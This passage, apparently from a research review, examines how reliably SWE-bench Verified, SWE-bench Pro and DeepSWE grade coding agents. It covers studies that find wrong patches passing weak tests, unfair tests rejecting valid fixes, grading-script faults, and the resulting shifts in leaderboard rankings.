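Other developers moved away from the benchmark more slowly. Alibaba reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May, and in June the tracking site Steel.dev also listed results from Google DeepMind, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek. In July, five months after the audit, Anthropic published the 96.0% score for Claude Opus 5, an average over five trials. It described each of the 500 tasks as "verified by human engineers as solvable", which was the aim of the 2024 review but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's findings. Anthropic left the score out of its summary table, which included three other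 versions of SWE-bench.

By September, Anthropic had dropped Verified. Its results for Claude Fable 5.1 cover only those three other versions, and it published them without explaining the change. Vals AI archived its leaderboard and no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have "saturated", meaning they are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. In November, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, compared eight current models on five newer benchmarks but not on SWE-bench Verified.

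Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to compare methods, as Shi and colleagues did in October 2026. This is reasonable when the same model attempts the same tasks with and without some form of help, because the same flawed tests grade both attempts. However, the flaws can still distort the result if the help reveals what the developers did. Shi and colleagues supplied descriptions of causes, which on a task like sympy-18199 could have mentioned the two problems missing from the issue. Part of the measured gain may therefore only have made up for flaws in the benchmark.

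## Wrong patches that pass: what stronger tests and proofs reveal

Django's `escape` function makes text safe to display on a web page by replacing special characters with codes. The SWE-bench Verified task django-11276 changes some of those codes, so that an apostrophe, for example, becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses in text into links. It has to convert escaped characters back first, so it must recognise the new codes too. The developers changed both functions. The coding agent Trae changed only `escape`. Its patch passed every test because, as Li, Xu and colleagues explain in *Probe to Generate* (2026), the tests check what `escape` returns but never pass the result to `urlize`.

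OpenAI's audit of Verified mainly found tests that reject correct patches. Several research teams have instead looked for wrong patches that pass, like this one. Their estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 8% to more than 30%.

### Tests that the grader leaves out

The easiest check uses tests that developers have already written but SWE-bench leaves out because the original pull request did not edit their files. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) collected 877 passing patches from three agents and ran every test file in each repository. They ignored tests of coding style, and repeated a test 20 times if it exposed a difference, to rule out random failures.

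Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes. Counting them as failures lowers the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. For example, one patch for django-13279 changed how Django writes session data in an older format. It passed the benchmark's tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoder could not read the new output.

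These 68 are among the best-supported false accepts in the literature, because the projects' developers wrote the tests, not someone trying to make an agent fail. But running more of the existing tests cannot expose a fault that no developer thought to test for.

### Comparing a patch with the reference patch

Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which searches for any input on which an agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently:

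1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. It picks up to ten of these functions. For each one, it shows GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model tries to repair it.
4. It runs each successful test 20 times with each patch, to discard tests with unstable results.

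PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. If all 260 counted as failures, the agent Learn-by-interact would lead the agent OpenHands by 2.2 points instead of 7.2.

However, many of the differences may be harmless. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 patches closely and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not tell from the issue or the repository whether the other 51 were correct.

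One of the wrong patches is for sympy-22714. SymPy should reject points with imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected ordinary points if the user had turned off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts points with imaginary coordinates as well as ordinary ones.

An undecided case is matplotlib-25311, in which saving a figure to a file crashes. The agent's patch saves the figure without its canvas, the object that draws it. After loading, the figure still has no canvas, whereas with the reference patch the canvas is available again. The issue asks only for the crash to stop, so Wang and colleagues could not say whether a missing canvas is a fault.

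They estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6.4 points. The estimate applies the share of certainly wrong patches in the sample (22 of 77) to all 260, then adds 23 patches that PatchDiff missed but that failed the projects' own tests. It counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%.

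### Writing more tests

PatchDiff looks for differences one patch at a time, but tests added to the benchmark itself can also grade future patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write such tests. The model receives the issue, the original tests and a tree of the repository's files. It narrows down where new tests belong in the same way that Agentless narrows down a fault, then writes 61 versions of them. When an agent's patch and the reference patch get different results on a new test, two of the researchers read the test and both patches and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

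They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with 92 wrong patches that had passed. They also checked SWE-bench Lite, where one task is to make seaborn, a charting library, ignore missing values when it fits a curve. The original test removes values from both the x and the y data. An IBM agent's patch drops the missing values from each list separately and stops with an error if their lengths then differ. It therefore fails when only x has a gap, which the new test checks.

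UTBoost also uncovered a fault in the grading program. SWE-bench identifies passing tests by searching the log for their names, but the search misread log entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. After Yu and colleagues fixed the search, 79 patches that had passed turned out to fail. GenProg's grader had a similar fault more than a decade earlier.

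Together, the new tests and the repaired search rejected 169 patches from 45 leaderboard entries, an average of fewer than four per entry. This lowered the average score by about 0.75 percentage points, but 11 entries changed rank. Amazon's agent had led devlo 55.0% to 54.2%, and afterwards they were tied at 53.6%.

### Building wrong patches on purpose

UTBoost can reveal a weak test only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it. Mutation testing, an older technique, doesn't need patches from agents. It makes small changes to correct code and runs the tests on each altered version. If a version behaves wrongly and still passes, the tests have a gap.

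Li and colleagues applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified with a system called PROBE. It alters the reference patch with 32 kinds of mechanical edit, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and also prompts GPT-5 mini to introduce plausible mistakes. For 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed all the tests. GPT-5 mini then writes tests that the reference patch passes and an altered version fails. For django-11276, the altered version contained a mistake in `urlize`. The new test runs text through both functions and checks the finished link, so it also rejects Trae's patch.

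SWE-ABS works along similar lines. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a March 2026 paper that shares two authors with *UTBoost*, describe these steps:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details, such as the wording of an error message.
2. A program works out which lines affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
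3. GPT-5 writes subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests. Three separate model judgements decide by majority whether each version really behaves differently.
4. If a wrong version passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to reject it. If a harmless version fails them, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The resulting tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries, or 19.8%. The rejected patches came from 251 tasks, half of the benchmark. Some are indisputably wrong. For example, in a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, one agent's patch turns the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is invalid syntax.

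Li and colleagues and the SWE-ABS team regraded several of the same leaderboard entries, which allows a direct comparison of their tests. These are the results for five of those entries:

| Entry | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
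| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

PROBE's tests lowered the score of each of the ten entries tested by 4.2 to 9.0 points. SWE-ABS's tests lowered the scores of 30 entries by an average of 14.56 points, and all 30 changed rank. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82 (1 means no change). Only 8.4 points had separated first place from thirtieth, so modest losses were enough to reorder the list.

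But the two sets of tests disagree on the corrected order. With PROBE's tests, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code stays ahead of live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. The regrading is therefore good evidence that small leads on the original leaderboard mean little, but it does not reliably show which agent is better.

### Proofs instead of tests

All these methods run code on chosen inputs, so they can find a fault but cannot show that none remains. A proof can cover every input. It requires a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a verifier, which is a program that checks whether the code meets the specification.

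In *SWE-PROOF* (September 2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first measured how often patches that pass the tests differ from the reference patch. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, resolved 85.0% of the tasks under the usual tests. For each passing patch, a language model acting as an auditor then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. Only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as resolved after this check.

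The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues give the share as 26.8%, but that is the difference in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

The specifications came next. In one task from Matplotlib, a plotting library, a user reports that the top of a histogram is cut off. The specification says that the plot's frame must enclose every point and that each side must touch one. Ma and colleagues built and checked each specification as follows:

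1. A language model writes the specification after reading the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests.
2. It translates the relevant code, before and after the fix, into a language that a verifier can process. The researchers did this separately for three verification systems, Nagini, Velvet and Lean.
3. For existing functions that the fix calls, it writes short statements of what they do, called axioms, which the proof takes for granted. A program tries to break each axiom with random inputs.
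4. The verifier must accept the fixed code, and reject both the faulty code and nearly all of a set of slightly altered fixes.
5. Other language models look for correct code that the specification would reject and wrong code that it would accept.

The proof covers the translated code, not the Python patch itself. Language models judge whether the two do the same thing, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this step is a weakness.

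They then tested whether specifications help an agent. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification, and in others it received a correct one. For comparison, further runs used specifications in structured English instead of a formal language. The figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verification systems.

| Specification | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a second check |
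|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% (auditor) |
| Formal, written by the agent | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof) |
| English, written by the agent | 84.2% | 57.2% (auditor) |
| Formal, supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof) |
| English, supplied | 97.8% | 80.0% (auditor) |

The comparison by Ma and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The two kinds of patch faced different second checks. The auditor could object to any difference from the reference patch, whereas a proof covers only what the specification mentions. Nobody reports how many of the proved patches the auditor would have accepted.

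The rise from 85.0% to 95.1% is a real gain on the hidden tests, but it doesn't depend on proofs, since the English specifications raised the score slightly more. About 3 of the 10 points came from showing the agent which code to change, since an agent given only the location resolved 88.2%. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the hidden tests, so some of the remaining gain may come from filling gaps in the issues, as the causes supplied by Shi and colleagues did.

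When the agent wrote its own formal specification, it resolved no more tasks than it did without one, even though nearly every patch that passed the hidden tests also had a valid proof. The problem was the specifications. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications without having to produce a patch, and only 56% of them passed an audit by three models. The most common defect, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. A specification for django-11276 that described only `escape` would have this defect, and Trae's patch could satisfy it with a valid proof.

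### Why the published rates differ

The table gives each result as a share of the passing patches. The PROBE figure is calculated from the scores of its ten entries. *UTBoost* does not give the total number of passing patches, so it has no row.

| Check | Passing patches | What counts against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests | 877 | Fails a test that the reference patch passes | 7.8% |
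| PROBE | about 3,850 | Fails a new test | 8.5% |
| PatchDiff, then reading by hand | 877 | Certainly wrong (estimate) | 11.0% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | Fails a new test | 19.8% |
| PatchDiff alone | 877 | Behaves differently | 29.6% |
| SWE-Proof's auditor | 425 | Behaves differently | 31.5% |

Much of the range comes from differences in how "wrong" is defined. The two highest figures treat a patch as wrong if a model could find any difference in its behaviour. When only patches that are certainly wrong are counted, PatchDiff's figure for the same set falls from 29.6% to 11.0%. If the differences that SWE-Proof's auditor found were errors about as often as those in Wang and colleagues' sample, roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches would be certainly wrong. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models to write the patches and to search them for faults.

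How far scores fall also depends heavily on the tests. On the same patches from the five leaderboard entries compared earlier, SWE-ABS's tests lowered scores by about twice as many points as PROBE's. Even a single method can give different results. SWE-ABS found that UTBoost's tests lowered scores by 0.70 points on average across 30 entries. Li and colleagues generated new UTBoost tests with GPT-5 mini and found a drop of 2.4 points across ten entries. The larger drop may be partly due to a newer model writing the tests.

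Differences between agents seem to matter less. The SWE-ABS paper also regraded patches from a range of models run in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-4o lost 6.4 of its 23.2 percentage points, or 28% of its passing patches, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 16.4 of 74.4, or 22%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more points only because more of its patches had passed originally.

### When a difference is not an error

All the new tests use the reference patch as their standard, so they can reject a valid fix for differing from it, a flaw OpenAI found in many of the original tests. In one pytest task, an option that makes Python stricter causes a crash when pytest displays raw bytes. The developers' fix displays the value through a function that also shortens it to 42 characters. SWE-ABS generated a test that requires at most 42 characters, although the issue includes no length limit.

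SWE-ABS inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found such unfair requirements in 53, and corrected them before calculating the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The unfair tests had survived two rounds in which GPT-5 was supposed to loosen them, which shows the limits of the automatic safeguards.

Some debatable requirements may also have remained after the inspection. The paper's main example is django-10973, which asks Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference patch converts the password to text, as environment variables require, but 25 agents' patches do not, so they fail if the password was entered as a number. The original tests use only text passwords, and the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention numbers. Calling the 25 patches wrong therefore applies a stricter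 standard than the issue sets, though a careful programmer might add the conversion.

PROBE's main safeguard is automatic. It rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or reordering independent lines, and discards any new test that fails on a rewritten version. A language model then screens the remaining tests. Together, the two steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting catches tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that require unnecessary behaviour. Every rewritten version of the pytest fix would still shorten its output to 42 characters, so only the language model could have caught a test that required this.

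Li and colleagues also read 66 of the 329 patches that PROBE's tests rejected. They report that all 66 were invalid, though they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found two-thirds of their patches undecidable. PROBE asks its model to ignore differences that the issue allows, which should remove many doubtful cases. But Li and colleagues' readers also had to choose between an incomplete patch and an unfair test, while Wang and colleagues could answer that they did not know.

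UTBoost's safeguard is a review by two researchers, who checked every flagged task but not every rejected patch. SWE-Proof's auditor has the weakest safeguard for this purpose. Its tests only have to pass with the reference patch, and Ma and colleagues do not report checking by hand whether the differences it found were errors. The 31.5% therefore measures how often patches differ, and is only weak evidence of how often they are wrong.

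Wang and colleagues' manual check is the most cautious of these, although it covered only 77 patches and one author made most of the judgements. Their 11.0% is the best-supported estimate for agents of that period, but it is probably low because it leaves out undecided patches and faults that no test triggered. Such faults are likely to be common, because different sets of added tests catch mostly different patches. On the same ten entries, PROBE's tests rejected 329 patches and UTBoost's rejected 129, but only 14 patches failed both. If the rejections were fair, each method missed most of the wrong patches that the other found.

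The evidence so far suggests that at least one in ten passing patches is wrong, but none of these studies covers the models that now score around 97% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-ABS found a similar weakness in the tests of SWE-bench Pro.

### Can models supply the missing checks?

Finding false accepts takes so much work that a model able to judge patches by reading them would be very useful. Ugare and Chandra tested this on 200 patches that live-SWE-agent had written with Gemini 3 Pro, half of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 each patch along with the reference patch, the hidden tests and the repository. Without running the project's code, it had to predict whether the two patches would get the same test results. It was right 93% of the time with their template for tracing code, which had also helped locate faults, and 87% without it. A simple comparison of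 the patches' text was right 73% of the time.

Reading code can reveal faults that are easy to overlook. In django-13670, two patches both appear to shorten a year to its last two digits. One of them calls `format`, which looks like Python's built-in function, but the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. The template led the model to look up that definition. The model's remaining errors came from assuming what a function does without tracing it, guessing an outside library's behaviour from names, or dismissing a real difference as irrelevant to the tests.

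The 93% measures the reader's agreement with the tests, including where the tests are wrong. To score 100%, the reader would have to accept Trae's patch for django-11276. PROBE's tests reject 8% of the passing patches from the same agent and model, and SWE-ABS's reject 16%, so some of the 100 patches in the "correct" half are probably wrong. Ugare and Chandra mainly want to replace slow test runs when training models, and agreement with the tests is the goal for that purpose, but it does not make the reader an independent check on the tests.

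Agents can also write tests themselves, but so far these are unreliable. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, a benchmark from October 2026, measured both kinds of mistake that a test can make. They gathered 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. The official tests had accepted 27,749 of them and rejected 54,830. An agent writes tests for each task, and the benchmark runs those tests on the faulty code, the reference patch and all the other patches. These are the results for four models:

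| Model | Tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a very demanding measure because a task has about 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict fails it. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce. The columns for wrong and correct patches are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected most of the wrong patches, but they also rejected or failed to give a usable verdict on half of the correct ones, so an agent that relied on such tests would often discard a good fix.

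These tests are much less reliable than the ones that exposed wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified. This may be largely because PROBE and SWE-ABS gave the model the reference patch, which a developer with a new bug does not have.

The scores also depend on the official tests, because "correct" and "wrong" here mean only that a patch passed or failed them. In one task, the web server Caddy should accept several default network addresses but stops at the second. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that ignores the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong. The test also required an error message when the address list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The benchmark counted both verdicts as mistakes, although the issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty list.

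## SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE: the replacements and their audits

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. By then another company, Datacurve, had released DeepSWE, a smaller benchmark with newly written tasks.

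### Larger tasks with stated requirements

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was designed to have harder tasks than Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. It excludes small changes, and its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and include new features as well as bug fixes. Each project supplies about 50 to 100 tasks, so no single project dominates as Django does in Verified.

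The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and fall into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Scale AI keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

The private sets are a precaution against contamination. Scale AI bought the commercial code from startups. The held-out set resembles the public one, so a model that scores much higher on the public tasks has probably seen them in training.

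The public repositories have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but the protection is weak because anyone can still download it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI mentions evidence of memorisation next to GPT-5.5's Pro score on the model's launch page.

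Scale AI built the tasks from pairs of consecutive commits, many of which had no clear description. People therefore wrote a new description for each task, with up to three parts:

- The **problem statement** reads like a GitHub issue.
- The **requirements** list behaviour that the hidden tests check.
- The **interface** gives the names of any new functions or classes that the tests use.

One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. According to the problem statement, the program should look up a book in Google Books when Amazon has no record of it, and return nothing if Google finds more than one match. Under the requirements, the new function must also be called `stage_from_google_books`, and the program must log a warning when there are several matches. An agent with only the problem statement would be unlikely to guess the function's name.

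GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro when given the full description and 8.4% when given only the problem statement. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent doesn't know what the tests require.

Some of the drop may instead come from losing hints. One Open Library requirement names a file, a list in that file and the value to add to the list, which almost fully describes the edit. An agent with that information has less to find and work out than a developer starting from an ordinary issue.

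### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the report of its July audit, says that scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues obtained the lower figure by running GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort in SWE-agent, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. The higher figure matches the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in R&D World's table from June 2026.

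Part of the rise comes from the limits on the runs. Under looser limits, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 at high effort resolved 41.8% of the tasks instead of 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% instead of 17.6%. Under the tight limits, GPT-5 at high effort failed 541 runs, and 394 of those ended without a submitted patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result under the looser limits, at 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise is 37 points rather than 57, which is still very fast for tasks that Deng and colleagues thought could take a professional hours or days.

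Scores on the commercial set were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 17.8%, and GPT-5 at high effort resolved 15.7%. The startups' code may be harder to work on, or training on the public projects' code may have raised the models' scores on the public set.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI checked the public tasks as follows:

1. An automated filter examined each task's description and tests along with models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks.
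2. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the repository and run the tests. A researcher then read their reports and made the final judgement.
3. In parallel, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis.

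The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

Most of the flaws were of four kinds:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details of the code that the description does not state | False reject |
| Underspecified description | It omits behaviour that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer | False reject |
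| Misleading description | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the request | False accept |

Strict tests and missing requirements were also the main flaws in Verified, where OpenAI called them "narrow" and "wide" tests. Rewriting the descriptions was meant to remove these flaws, but each added sentence can also contradict a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

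#### Where the two reviews disagree

The engineers marked more tasks as broken than the agent-assisted review did, and more often found several flaws in the same task. The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of the public set (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review.

OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted count is conservative. This is plausible for weak tests, because knowing the repository well does not change whether a check is missing. It is less clear for vague descriptions, because the agents could search the surrounding code for a convention that settled the question, and an engineer who had not done so might have called a fair task underspecified.

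Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. Like OpenAI's audit of Verified, the filter could easily miss weak tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts. On Verified, SWE-ABS's generated tests rejected patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests in half of the tasks. The true share of Pro tasks with weak tests is therefore probably well above 9.4%.

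As on Verified, the best scores are higher than would be possible if no model could pass the broken tasks. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which means it failed about 144 tasks, so it passed at least 56 of the 200 judged broken in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests can explain about 30 of those passes. The other 26 or more could be due to good guesses, remembered fixes or tasks that were fairer than the reviewers thought.

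#### After the audit

Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its totals but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can check the judgements or recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone. This matters because OpenAI stood to gain from discrediting the benchmark, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% in R&D World's table, well behind Claude Opus 4.8 with 69.2%. But OpenAI also had to retract its own advice after only five months.

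Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply or a corrected version. Some developers still use the benchmark. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August paper about a model for scientific work, describes the tasks as "human-verified". The model's developers dropped none of them, but did alter the containers so that agents could not find the answers in the repository's history.

### Datacurve's comparison

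Two months before OpenAI counted broken tasks, Datacurve counted wrong test verdicts on individual patches, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its judgements with the test results.

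| Benchmark | Wrong patches that the tests accepted | Correct patches that the tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The 900 attempts on Pro cover only 30 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. One unfair test can reject correct patches in all 30 attempts at its task. If seven of the 30 tasks had such a test, the share of such tasks in the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

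Datacurve also had an obvious interest in the result, and the judge could have made mistakes. If it approved wrong patches, Pro's tests would have looked too strict. But the same judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests, so it was not simply erratic. DeepSWE may have been easier to judge because its descriptions and tests were written together.

OpenAI's audit gives some independent support for the 24%. Excluding tasks whose main flaw was weak tests, the agent-assisted review found about 170 broken tasks and the engineers found about 180, or 23% to 25% of the public set. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct patch and the tests for the others rejected none, roughly 24% of correct patches would fail. The close match is partly coincidence, since agents pass some of the broken tasks. Still, two companies using different methods both found that false rejects are common on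 Pro.

### How grading errors shrink a gap

Grading errors make good and bad agents look more alike. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch for a share *t* of the tasks. Let *r* be the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong patches that they accept. The agent's expected score is:

score = *t* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*) × *a*

Take two invented agents that attempt 100 tasks each. Agent A writes 80 correct patches and Agent B writes 60. With Datacurve's error rates, they would score as follows:

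| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Correct patches that Pro accepts (76%) | 60.8 | 45.6 | 15.2 |
| Wrong patches that Pro accepts (8.5%) | 1.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| **Score on Pro** | **62.5** | **49.0** | **13.5** |
| **Score on DeepSWE** | **79.2** | **59.5** | **19.7** |

False rejects lower Agent A's score more because it has more correct patches to lose, and false accepts raise Agent B's score more because it has more wrong ones. For any two agents, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *r* − *a*, which is 0.675 for Pro and 0.986 for DeepSWE. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance, so Pro would need about 2.2 times as many tasks as a perfectly graded benchmark to separate the same two agents equally well.

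This calculation follows VentureBeat's wording, in which 24% is a share of the correct patches and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones. If Datacurve instead divided both counts by the total number of patches, the error rates would be much higher. For example, if half of all patches were correct, the rates would be 48% of the correct patches and 17% of the wrong ones. The gap of 20 points would then shrink to 7.

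Error rates that are the same for both agents shrink the gap between their scores without changing which agent is ahead, but different rates can reverse the order. Suppose Agent B now writes 75 correct patches, still five fewer than Agent A, but tends to choose the same function names as the developers. If the tests reject 18% of Agent B's correct patches and 30% of Agent A's, Agent B scores 63.6 and Agent A scores 57.7. Repeating the runs would not correct this, because the same tests would reject the same kinds of patches each time.

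Datacurve's rates cannot hold for every model on Pro. With a false-reject rate of 24%, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, but Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Either the 30 sampled tasks had more false rejects than average, or Mythos 5 was better than the sampled models at producing the specific behavior the tests check for. The formula is therefore unreliable for estimating an agent's true ability from its published score.

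### DeepSWE

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 active repositories, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve commissioned people to invent new changes to existing projects instead of collecting past pull requests. It never submitted the solutions to those projects, so there is no published fix for a model to memorise or look up. The median is one task per repository, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Datacurve's James Shi, so a model gains less from knowing a few famous projects well. The tasks use TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go.

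The authors also wrote a grading program, called a verifier, for each task. It is supposed to check what the software does, regardless of how the agent wrote the code. In the invented calendar example, the verifier would call `february_days` for 1900 and 2000 without referring to `is_leap`. It would accept the correct patch with the unexpected function name and reject the patch that omits the rule for years divisible by 400.

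#### An outside check of the answer key

A reference solution should pass its task's tests. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, checked this for all 113 tasks five days after the benchmark's release, in less than an hour and for less than a dollar. At first every solution failed because the computer lacked software that the grading system needed. After Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed and four failed. The four failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

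Kim did not establish why. The tasks may be faulty, the tests may give unstable results, or software that the tasks depend on may have changed since Datacurve built them. If the four verifiers reject every correct patch, the highest possible score is 96.5%, and at least 3.5% of the tasks produce false rejects.

The 3.5% failure rate is about three times the 1.1% that Datacurve reported, but the two results do not conflict, because a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four failures about 29% of the time. The higher rate is still far below the estimates for Pro. The failures are more worrying as a sign that Datacurve may have skipped a basic check before release that SWE-bench applied to every task in 2023.

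Kim also searched for an existing version of the solution to one of the 113 tasks and found none. This supports Datacurve's claim that the tasks are original, but only for that task.

#### Small leads on a small benchmark

Hand-written tasks are expensive, so DeepSWE has only 113, too few to reliably separate models with similar scores. Each configuration on its leaderboard attempts the full set four times in mini-SWE-agent. This reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but a different choice of 113 tasks could still change a score of about 70% by several points.

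A small lead means little, as two comparisons of the same models show. In OpenAI's September 2026 figures, reproduced by Vellum, GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7%, a difference of fewer than two tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran both models in Codex and found the opposite order, with 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol.

DeepSWE's design addresses Pro's main faults, and the evidence so far suggests that its tests make far fewer mistakes. But the figures of 0.3% and 1.1% come from Datacurve's own review of 30 tasks. The outside check covered only whether the reference solutions pass, so it could not find verifiers that accept wrong patches. Pro also has the advantage that its tasks are changes real developers chose to make.

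### The benchmarks in the November 2026 releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the model's scores on two newer coding benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0, from Cognition, tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. FrontierSWE v2 is a separate benchmark with a similar name.

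| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

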